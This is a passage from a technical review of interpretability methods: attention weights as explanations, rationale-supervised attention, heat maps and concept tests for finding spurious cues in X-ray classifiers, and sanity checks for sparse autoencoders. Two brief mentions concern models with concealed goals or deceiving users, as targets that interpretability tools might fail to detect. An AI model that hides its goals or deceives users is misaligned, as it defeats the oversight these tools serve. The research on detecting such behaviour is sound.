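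Wiegreffe and Pinter exposed a further weakness in the original tests by setting all the attention weights equal and retraining the classifiers. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles and from 0.942 to 0.934 on newsgroup posts. These classifiers hardly need attention, so it is unsurprising and uninformative that shuffling their weights has little effect. On the diabetes records, however, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

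Their most direct evidence comes from a diagnostic model, a small network that processes each word without its neighbours and then takes a weighted average of the results. In most versions, the experimenters set the weights instead of letting the network learn them. If a set of weights marks informative words, it should help this network to classify.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDb |
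|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitator with different attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original classifier's weights were the best guide on three of the four datasets. The imitator's weights did worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews, even though the imitator classified those reviews about as well as the original. The original's weights therefore carry information that the imitator's lack. Anaemia is the exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to imbalanced data and a few strongly predictive words. The diabetes comparison is harder to interpret, because the imitator's own F1 had dropped to 0.690 at the λ they used.

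### Words and positions

A heat map can be read as showing that the classifier gave this output because the weight lay on "waste" and not elsewhere, or only that this set of weights was enough to produce the output. The alternative-explanation test refutes the first reading but not the second, which is weaker. The same ambiguity arose with the loan applicant who had two sufficient grounds for refusal.

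The test also doesn't show that the word "waste" was unimportant, because it changes the weights, not the text. With the context-mixing encoder in the three-word example, shifting all the weight to "film" hardly affects the prediction. Deleting "dull" from the review could still affect it a great deal, because the numbers at the other two positions depend on that word. The heat map colours a word, but the weight belongs to a position, and the list of numbers at that position may contain information from the whole sentence. Jain and Wallace suspect that this mixing causes the low correlations, and their better results with word-by-word encoders support this explanation.

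The diagnostic model shows that trained weights tend to fall on words that are informative about the label, but it measures how useful those words are to a different network. Words highlighted by a person would presumably help that network too, but they would reveal nothing about the LSTM. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their imitator models should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention.

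Neither paper, then, justifies using the raw weights to tell which words a prediction depended on. A direct check is to remove the highlighted input and run the model again. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, did this with the input that had the largest weight. The model's confidence in its answer should have fallen, but it rose in 31% of cases for Yelp reviews, 28% for news articles and 40% for questions about images.

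Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether a word supports or opposes the classifier's prediction. A restaurant review may mention "good service" and "horrible garbage", and both phrases get positive weights although only the second supports a negative verdict. When Liu and colleagues multiplied each weight by its gradient, which can be positive or negative, the failure rates fell to 2%, 3% and 6%. Their test counts any rise in confidence as a failure, however small, so some of the failures are probably trivial.

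### Training attention to look right

A developer can train a model to produce a better-looking heat map. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) did this in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, for classifiers that judge what one party in a sentence feels about another. Annotators had marked the words that express the feeling, such as "respect" in "I respect my collaborator". During training, the researchers penalized any difference between the attention weights and the annotators' markings. On the MPQA corpus of news text, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.7%.

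They then showed crowd workers the heat maps of both models side by side, for sentences that both had classified correctly. In about 700 judgements, the workers found the attention trained on highlights sensible 93.3% of the time and ordinary attention 87.9% of the time. They preferred the attention trained on highlights 34.7% of the time and ordinary attention 18.0% of the time, and the rest were ties.

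To test faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues masked each word in turn and noted which one lowered the model's confidence most. In the model trained on highlights, that word ranked 17th by attention on average, and the words ranked above it held 0.688 of the total weight. They expected 0.5 by chance and concluded that the explanations were mostly plausible but poorly faithful.

That benchmark is too low when the weights are uneven. Suppose one word holds 70% of the weight in a 30-word sentence. A word picked at random will then have at least 70% of the weight ranked above it 29 times out of 30. The result is therefore weak evidence that attention did worse than chance, and attention may have done somewhat better than chance. Still, a reader who looks only at the few words with the most weight will often miss the one that mattered most.

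The same training worked much better on a second corpus, which concerns who helps or harms whom. When the model's prediction was correct, the most influential word rose from about eighth place to second. Annotators had marked fewer than two words per example on average, against more than four in the news corpus, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that the superfluous words marked in the news corpus misdirected the training. Attention that matches human highlights may therefore be faithful or not, and the crowd workers had no way to tell which.

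Recent work shows how easily developers can get attention weights to match the words people highlight. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention units, called heads, to classify social media posts as normal, offensive or hateful. During training, they penalised a single head when its weights differed from the annotators' highlights. The overlap score below reflects how often the model's highlights and the annotators' overlap by at least half.

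| Strength of the penalty | Overlap with human highlights | F1 of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.019 | 0.671 |
| 0.05 | 0.397 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.537 | 0.683 |
| 100 | 0.572 | 0.694 |

Overlap rose thirtyfold and the classifier got no worse. It made little difference which head Eilertsen and colleagues trained, as the 12 heads of one layer all reached between 0.528 and 0.551. The other 143 heads can still carry whatever information the classification uses. In one example, a hateful post that compared refugees to rabid foxes, the training moved the attention onto the words that annotators had marked. The probability of "hate speech" rose from 7% to 39%, but the model still chose the wrong label, "offensive".

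Training a classifier to produce more plausible attention can lower its performance. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, trained LSTM classifiers in a similar way and found no loss on hate speech or restaurant reviews, but some loss on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They attribute this loss to the annotation instructions, which led annotators to leave out words that both sentences shared.

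When developers have trained a heat map to match human highlights, a match is expected whether or not the classifier depends on the highlighted words. The match is therefore evidence that the training worked, not that the explanation is faithful. The training may also have changed what the classifier depends on, as it seems to have in Zhong and colleagues' second corpus, but only a separate test can establish that.

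Eilertsen and colleagues ran two such tests and describe their explanations as more faithful, but the results are mixed. Removing the highlighted words lowered the model's confidence by 0.417, slightly less than the 0.447 for ordinary BERT attention. Keeping only the highlighted words raised confidence by 0.013, an improvement over the 0.057 drop with ordinary attention. However, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cautions that scores of this second kind can rank methods but are hard to interpret in absolute terms.

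*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several approaches and found none that was best on every measure. On the English posts, another training method matched human highlights far less well than Eilertsen and colleagues' method (0.141 against 0.539), but removing the words it highlighted lowered the classifier's confidence more (0.479 against 0.417). The annotators often disagreed about which words to highlight, so even the training target is partly a matter of choice.

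Training for plausibility can also hide a flaw. In *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*, Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2021) point out that in the sentence-comparison dataset, words about animals and the outdoors are much more common in one class than in the others. A classifier can use these words as a shortcut. A faithful heat map would then highlight them and look wrong to anyone who did not know about the bias. If developers trained the attention to match human highlights, the map would look reasonable, but the classifier might still use the shortcut.

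Some researchers still prefer to judge explanations by their agreement with people. *Learning to Explain* (2026) calls this the more principled standard for high-stakes uses and trains a separate network to predict human highlights from attention patterns. This approach suits a moderator who will judge the post herself and wants to find the relevant passage quickly, but not one who wants to know whether the classifier flagged the post for a bad reason.

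## Looking for an unknown flaw in X-ray classifiers

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether explanation methods can reveal a flaw that their user does not already suspect. In its imaginary case, an engineer receives a trained classifier that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, which a hospital is about to start using. Nobody has told her that the classifier relies on a hospital tag in the images.

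An X-ray classifier can score well on a test while relying on a shortcut, as the fish classifier did with anglers' fingers. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, mention a pneumonia detector that relied on markers specific to each hospital, which predicted pneumonia because it was more common at some hospitals than at others. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites COVID-19 classifiers that had learned traces of how hospitals acquired their images.

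### Planting the flaw

Adebayo and colleagues added three cues to images: a small text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Their models sorted X-rays of children's hands into five age groups, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or recognised ten breeds of dog. Each cue appeared in only one class. In the hand X-rays, that class was children who had not reached puberty, so a model could recognise the group without using the bones.

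To find out whether a model had really picked up a cue, they took images without it that the model had assigned to other classes, added the cue and counted how many moved to the cue's class:

spurious score = P(model predicts the cue's class with the cue added | it predicted another class without it)

If the tag moves 90 of 100 such X-rays to "before puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model flawed if it scored above 0.85 for a cue, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. This check is useful because a network may ignore what experimenters plant in its data. It also limits the study to severe flaws, and a milder dependence on a cue would presumably be harder to detect.

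They then compared the explanations of flawed and normal models in three ways.

| Measure | What it compares | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | The flawed model's explanation of an image with the cue, and an ideal explanation that marks only the cue | Similar |
| Unknown cue | The flawed and the normal model's explanations of an image without the cue | Different |
| False alarm | The flawed and the normal model's explanations of an image with the cue | Different |

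The unknown-cue measure represents the case where an engineer happens to inspect only images without the tag. If the flawed model's explanations look like a normal model's, nothing will alert her to the flaw.

### Heat maps

For heat maps, Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity by SSIM. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the averages for the hand X-rays:

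| Cue and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known cue | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown cue | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

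An engineer who suspects the tag can take tagged images, request a heat map for the "before puberty" score and check whether the map highlights the tag. All four methods did reasonably well at this, and the results for stripes were similar. For the blur, none of them produced a map close to the ideal one.

Guided Backpropagation scored highest on the known tag but also gave the most false alarms. A likely reason is that it tends to draw edges, and printed letters have sharp edges whether or not the model uses them.

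The other methods gave false alarms too. Adebayo and colleagues also compared normal models' maps of tagged images with the ideal map for a flawed model. For dog photographs, the similarity was 0.73 to 0.81, against 0.71 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag. With the plain gradient, the normal models matched the ideal map slightly better than the flawed ones (0.76 against 0.71). Part of this may be due to SSIM. The ideal map is blank except at the tag, so any map that is faint almost everywhere will resemble it over most of the image. Either way, a user can't tell from these scores whether the model relies on the tag.

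The numbers support the conclusion about unknown cues less strongly. Adebayo and colleagues report that maps of untagged images give no sign of the flaw. But for three of the four methods, the similarity between maps from flawed and normal models was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ. This difference is hard to interpret without a baseline, because two normal models trained from different random weights would also produce somewhat different maps.

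A simpler reason to expect failure is that the engineer has no normal model to compare with, and a heat map can only colour the picture in front of her. If the picture has no tag, the map can at most mark the empty spot where a tag would be.

### Concepts and training examples

TCAV, a concept activation method, measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept that the user chooses. She collects images that contain the concept, such as a wrist or a hospital tag, and trains a linear classifier to distinguish their activations at some layer from those of other images. The weights *v* of this classifier give a direction in the space of activations. If *S* is the class score and *h* the list of activations, then

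sensitivity to the concept = ∇<sub>h</sub>*S* · *v*

which is the rate at which the score changes as the activations move in that direction.

Adebayo and colleagues used TCAV to test the planted cues as concepts, along with parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, such as the finger joints and the wrist. When they included the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV detected that the flawed models relied on it, but it did not detect reliance on the blur. When they included only the anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference between flawed and normal models for any cue. The scores may still have differed, but the test would have given an engineer no evidence of a flaw. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the heat maps.

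A related method, ACE, cuts images into segments and tests those, so the user doesn't have to choose concepts. In a trial on images with the tag, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of them, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur.

The remaining family of methods ranks training examples. Influence functions estimate how much the model's error on a test image would change if a given training image counted for more in training. When the test image contained a cue, the rankings for flawed models had more training images with that cue near the top than the rankings for normal models did. This was true for all three cues, including the blur. When the test image lacked the cue, the rankings for flawed and normal models again did not differ significantly.

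One way of scoring such rankings is to measure the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the same class as the test image. This score was misleading because it rose in the flawed models, so a user who took a high share as a good sign would trust those models more. The rise is understandable, since a cue that occurs in only one class gives the images of that class something in common.

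### The study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could use these explanations. They recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of two groups that the model might rely on irrelevant cues. Some participants saw explanations, while others, as a control, saw only the model's predictions. The model classified dog breeds, so the study is not direct evidence about radiologists.

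| Median rating | Not told, normal model | Not told, flawed model | Told, normal model | Told, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-example ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No method led the uninformed participants to reject the flawed model. Among those who knew what to look for, only the TCAV users rejected it, with a median of 2.

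The explanations had some effect on the uninformed group. All three methods lowered the flawed model's median rating from 4 to 3, and each difference from the control condition was statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, participants also rated the normal model higher than the flawed one. But a rating of 3 is neutral and is unlikely to stop a deployment. One-point differences also call for some caution, because informed participants who saw only predictions gave the flawed model a higher median rating than the normal one.

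People can see a flaw in a heat map and still not act on it. Three of the same researchers had seen this in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). They trained a classifier on images of birds against a sky and dogs against a bamboo forest, and heat maps correctly highlighted the backgrounds. In the user study, most participants who saw heat maps from a flawed model noticed that the maps did not highlight what they had expected. The median ratings were 2 or 3, depending on the method, and some participants still recommended the model.

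### Wolves in the snow and horses with a tag

These results seem to conflict with several well-known successes. In the most famous, *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

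Researchers showed 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course ten predictions from a classifier that labeled pictures as wolves or huskies. They included a husky in snow that the classifier had called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it had called a husky. The students then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, a method that perturbs an input many times and fits a simple model to the changes in output. The number who mentioned the snow or background rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

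Most of the students discovered the flaw without being told about the snow. But the two mistakes suggested that the background mattered, and nearly half of the students had guessed the flaw before they saw any explanation. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues ran a better-controlled version with crowd workers. Participants studied a biased husky-and-wolf classifier's answers, with or without heat maps, then predicted its answers to new photographs without help. By the third session, those who had trained without heat maps were right 62.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for those who had trained with GradCAM and 78.0% for those who had trained with SmoothGrad. Another group saw maps that contained no information about the classifier and reached only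 61.4%, so the benefit didn't come just from having something to look at. This is good evidence that heat maps can teach people about a visible background cue. However, none of the methods helped when Colin and colleagues used ImageNet photographs, half of which the model had misclassified.

Explanations have also uncovered flaws that nobody planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier trained on a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. Its heat maps for horses concentrated on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming the source. Researchers had used the collection for years without noticing the tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues added it to a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

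In the same study, a neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that made the photographs square, because the padding around an aeroplane was usually plain blue. The researchers had looked through heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing this. They found it with SpRAy, a program that groups similar heat maps into clusters, which makes unusual ones easier to notice.

### Confirming a flaw and discovering one

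The conflict largely disappears once we separate confirming a suspected flaw from discovering an unsuspected one. If the engineer already suspects a flaw, she chooses images that contain the cue and requests an explanation for the class that goes with it. Otherwise, she has to come across such images by chance, notice the highlighted cue among everything else and recognise it as irrelevant.

How likely she is to come across the cue depends on how common it is. If a share *q* of the images contains it, the probability of seeing it at least once in *n* randomly chosen images is

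1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>n</sup>

For the horse tag, *q* was about 0.2, so 20 heat maps of horses would have a 99% chance of including a tagged photograph. If a cue appears in one image out of a thousand, 20 heat maps would have a 2% chance of including it.

The unknown-cue measure therefore represents the worst case. An engineer with access to the training images in the hand study would see the tag on every child's X-ray in one of the five age groups. She might well notice it on the heat maps, although she could then raise a false alarm about a model that ignores the tag. If she had only the model and some X-rays from another hospital, she might never see a tag. The blur is a problem in both situations because she could look straight at it and see nothing unusual.

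She also has the least need for an explanation method when she is confirming a suspicion. Once she suspects the tag, she can paste it onto other X-rays and count how often the prediction changes. This measure, the spurious score, directly tests whether the tag affects the output. An explanation method would be much more valuable if it could help her find which feature to test.

### Later attempts at discovery

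Many newer methods still leave this step to the user. *Mask of Truth*, a study of medical image classifiers, notes that techniques for detecting bias often look for a single type, which must be known beforehand. According to *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), methods that reduce shortcuts during training are not designed to show which cue a model uses or where it appears in the image.

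*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes attempts to automate the search by looking for outliers among explanations or among a model's internal representations of concepts. Outliers give an expert places to look, but she still has to judge whether each one is a flaw. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on data in which the cue accompanied a class in up to 98% of cases and some groups of exceptions had only eight training images. It performed poorly with complex cues and with such severe imbalance.

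In the same comparison, counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistently effective way to correct flawed models. A program alters an image until the classifier changes its answer, and an expert judges whether the image now really shows the other class. If the program can change the diagnosis by adding a tag, the expert sees the tag even though the original image had none. This avoids the main limitation of heat maps. But in experiments an unbiased model can take the expert's place, so good results do not establish that a person would notice a subtle change such as a blur.

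Another approach is to look for an unknown flaw by testing a series of guesses. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), a language-model agent proposes several cues that a classifier might depend on, writes code to test them and revises its list after each experiment. This method can find only cues that the agent proposes and can vary in an image. It may miss some medical cues, since *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites evidence that models can predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it.

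Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, ran a test close to the original one. They added tags, bright lines or a covered strip to chest X-rays and trained classifiers to recognise an enlarged heart. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for patches of the image, and Attri-Net, a classifier with built-in heat maps, marked these cues best. Guided Backpropagation marked them about equally whether or not the classifier relied on them, consistent with the false alarms in the earlier study. But Sun and colleagues scored the methods only on images where adding the cue changed the prediction, and no people took part. Their results support using SHAP to confirm a flaw but don't show that an engineer would discover one.

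Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) gave the most direct reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They object that the three measures are hard to interpret and can't be compared across families of methods. In one of their tests, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, while ideal maps scored a perfect 1.

They proposed training a second classifier to recognise flawed models from their explanations. For each cue, they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal models on pictures of simple shapes, then trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on the rest. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. With integrated gradients, the second classifier reached 0.72 to 0.83 on one dataset and 0.99 to 1.00 on the other. On the second dataset, it did almost as well with images that lacked the cue and belonged to unrelated classes, where people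 could see nothing suspicious.

Heat maps can therefore contain information about a flaw that their readers cannot see. But the second classifier learned from 140 models that the experimenters had already labelled as flawed or normal, and the flawed ones all had the same cue. An engineer who has one model and does not know what is wrong with it has no such examples. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that new techniques are needed to use the hidden information.

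The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI models they used were deliberately biased, e.g., towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of about 73%. Heat maps that highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, did not help the clinicians regain that accuracy. Their task was to diagnose patients rather than audit the model, so they had less reason than the engineer to ask why the map was bright in the wrong place.

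## Sparse autoencoders compared with random baselines

TCAV can only test concepts that its user supplies. A sparse autoencoder produces its own list of candidate concepts, called features, from a network's activations, and a language model then writes a label for each. Sparse autoencoders therefore appeal to people who don't yet know what they are looking for, such as the researchers at Anthropic who searched a model's features for a concealed goal. But a label can sound plausible even if the network doesn't use the feature. Two groups used randomised controls to test whether the usual quality scores can be used to detect such cases.

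### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single activation in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so reading activations one at a time is not very informative. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than a layer has activations by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. The layer's list of activations *x* is then the sum of a few such directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

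A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. Its encoder computes a strength *z*<sub>j</sub> for every feature *j* in a long list called the dictionary:

*z* = ReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction *d*<sub>j</sub> and adds up the results to rebuild the activations:

*x̂* = Σ<sub>j</sub> *z*<sub>j</sub>*d*<sub>j</sub> + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

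Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ<sub>j</sub> *z*<sub>j</sub>

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises activity so that most strengths are zero for any given input, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Newer designs limit activity in other ways. TopK, for example, keeps only the *k* strongest features for each token (a word or word fragment) and sets the rest to zero. The main comparison in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary of 73,728 features for a layer with 2,304 activations, with about 160 features active at a time.

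Suppose a layer has only two activations, (3, 1), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.95, 0.32). The autoencoder can accurately rebuild (3, 1) from the first two directions with strengths 3 and 1, or from the third alone with a strength of about 3.16. The penalty is 4λ for the first reconstruction and 3.16λ for the second, so training favours the single feature. But the later layers of the network may use the two activations separately. The training objective does not depend on what those layers do, so a good reconstruction with few features may not describe the network's own computation.

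### Labels and interpretability scores

Tens of thousands of features are too many to label by hand, so Korznikov and colleagues used a common automated procedure. For each feature, they collected the passages that activated it most strongly, up to 15, and the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote a short description of what the passages had in common. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then received the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature, and predicted which ones did. The automated interpretability score is the share of correct predictions.

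This version of the test is called detection. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. In simulation, the scorer predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths.

All three scores measure how well a label predicts which text activates a feature, not whether the feature affects the network's output. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an untrained network. One feature activated on the word "papers", and its label was that the word often refers to written documents such as academic papers and court documents. This is true of the word, but the network had learned nothing about documents.

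A label can also be too broad and still score well. Another feature, from a network with random weights, was labelled as adjectives describing size, although its strongest examples all contained the word "small". Since the comparison passages are chosen at random, few of them will mention size, so the scorer can sort most passages correctly even if the feature doesn't respond to "huge".

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

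Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on several language models from the Pythia family, the smallest with 70 million weights and the largest with 6.9 billion. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model with its original random weights, before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the network)
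- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looked different every time it occurred

The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had the language model Llama 3.1 70B label them, and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing. The score was the probability that the scorer ranked a correct example above an incorrect one, so guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. Detection and several measures of reconstruction showed a similar pattern.

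The overlap was smaller in small models, where the random versions scored relatively low. This may explain why an earlier study of one-layer networks found that the scores distinguished trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models and one collection of text, so it is uncertain how far the result extends to other models.

### How structure in the text survives

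The words in a text are already sparse, because any given word appears in only a few places. A random network doesn't remove this structure. Suppose that the incoming activations are *x* = *Dz*, where *D* is a table of feature directions and *z* is a list of strengths that are mostly zero. If a layer multiplies them by a random table of weights *W*, the result is

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The directions have changed from *D* to *WD*, but the strengths are the same. An autoencoder trained on *Wx* can therefore find a feature that fires on "papers", just as one trained on the embeddings could. Similarly, the outlines in saliency maps survived randomisation because they were already in the photograph.

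This derivation is incomplete because real networks also contain non-linear steps. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random networks with a ReLU and found that the output still looked sparse. With word embeddings, the output was even easier to describe with few features than the input. Random networks may therefore add to the sparse structure as well as preserve it, but the study does not establish which effect matters more. In the noise control, where a word no longer had a fixed embedding, scores dropped to near guessing, which suggests that consistent embeddings are essential.

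Some researchers found the result unsurprising. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* pointed out that features that fire on a single token are the easiest to label, and that all the paper's examples from random networks were of this kind. The thread also cites a 2023 Anthropic control experiment on a one-layer network with random weights. Many of its features fired on single tokens such as "file" or "nature", and Anthropic's researchers could not make much sense of the others. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of words alone.

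Heap and colleagues had expected a difference of this sort and measured it. For each feature, let *p*<sub>t</sub> be the share of its total activation that falls on token *t* in its strongest examples. The entropy of these shares is

*H* = −Σ<sub>t</sub> *p*<sub>t</sub> log *p*<sub>t</sub>

The entropy of the tokens a feature fires on is 0 if it fires only on "papers" and about 2.1 if it fires equally on eight different tokens. In trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise with depth.

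High entropy alone doesn't make a feature abstract, because the noise control had consistently high entropy and its labels were useless. Entropy is more informative when combined with the interpretability score. In the largest randomised models, features that fired on many different tokens tended to have poor labels, whereas the trained model also had some that matched their labels well. An average of the interpretability scores hides this difference, because it counts a feature for one word as much as a feature for an idea.

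### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four designs of autoencoder on these activations, each with 3,200 features and the correct average number active. For every true direction, they found the closest learned direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

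When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features at a similarity above 0.8. TopK's success shows that the task was possible. Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to TopK's strict limit on active features, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

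In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. The four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

The frequencies explain much of this gap. They were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10<sup>−5.5</sup> to 10<sup>−1.2</sup>, so the most common share *q* of the features accounts for roughly

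1 − 10<sup>−4.3*q*</sup>

of all occurrences. For *q* = 0.08 this is about 55%. An autoencoder can thus account for more than half of what happens in the data while missing 92% of the features. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to find a rare but dangerous feature, such as one that is active only when a model deceives its user.

The artificial features occurred independently of one another, though real features presumably do not. TopK also did best on a second artificial benchmark with correlated features, but it had no such advantage in the tests on real language models.

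### Partly frozen autoencoders

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three versions in which one part stayed random. The frozen decoder keeps its random directions. The soft-frozen decoder can change each direction, but the cosine similarity to the starting direction must stay at or above 0.8. The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so training changes only the decoder and a threshold for each feature.

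Unlike the control used by Heap and colleagues, this one uses a fully trained language model, whose activations contain learned structure. It tests whether the scores show when an autoencoder has failed to learn that structure.

Besides reconstruction and interpretability, the comparison covered probing and editing. Probing picks the single feature that best separates, for example, texts about one profession from other texts, and measures how accurately a simple classifier can sort the texts using that feature alone. Guessing would score 0.5. Editing tests whether features can be used to change one fact without disturbing others. For example, researchers transfer some feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The editing score is the average of success at changing the target fact and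 success at preserving the others.

The best frozen results were close to those of the fully trained autoencoders: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. However, no single frozen version achieved all three. These are the detailed results for BatchTopK on the language model Gemma 2 2B:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
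|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which was much worse at editing, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which was worse at probing. The interpretability result also seems to come from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.88 in the detailed results.

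The claim that the frozen versions match the trained ones is therefore too strong. Across three layers in two language models, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing, and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. With only three training runs per version, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equally good.

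Some of the close results for editing are also uninformative, because the trained autoencoders hardly worked as editing tools in the other two layers. Every version scored between 0.48 and 0.54 in those layers. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, with full marks for preserving the other facts and none for changing the target. One frozen autoencoder explained none of the variance and was at chance in probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for its fully trained counterpart.

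### How much the frozen versions can learn

One objection is that these baselines aren't very random. The interpretability score depends on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, and both versions with a frozen decoder train the encoder without restriction. Their good scores show that an autoencoder can learn recognisable firing patterns even with fixed decoder directions. This is less surprising than finding such patterns without any learning.

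The frozen encoder is the better control for labels, and it scored lower. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, while the fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90. Still, some random firing patterns received good labels. One possible reason is that a trained language model gives similar activations to related passages, so even a random direction will sometimes respond to a recognisable topic.

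The soft-frozen decoder can learn even more than the others. A direction *d* with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction *s* has the form

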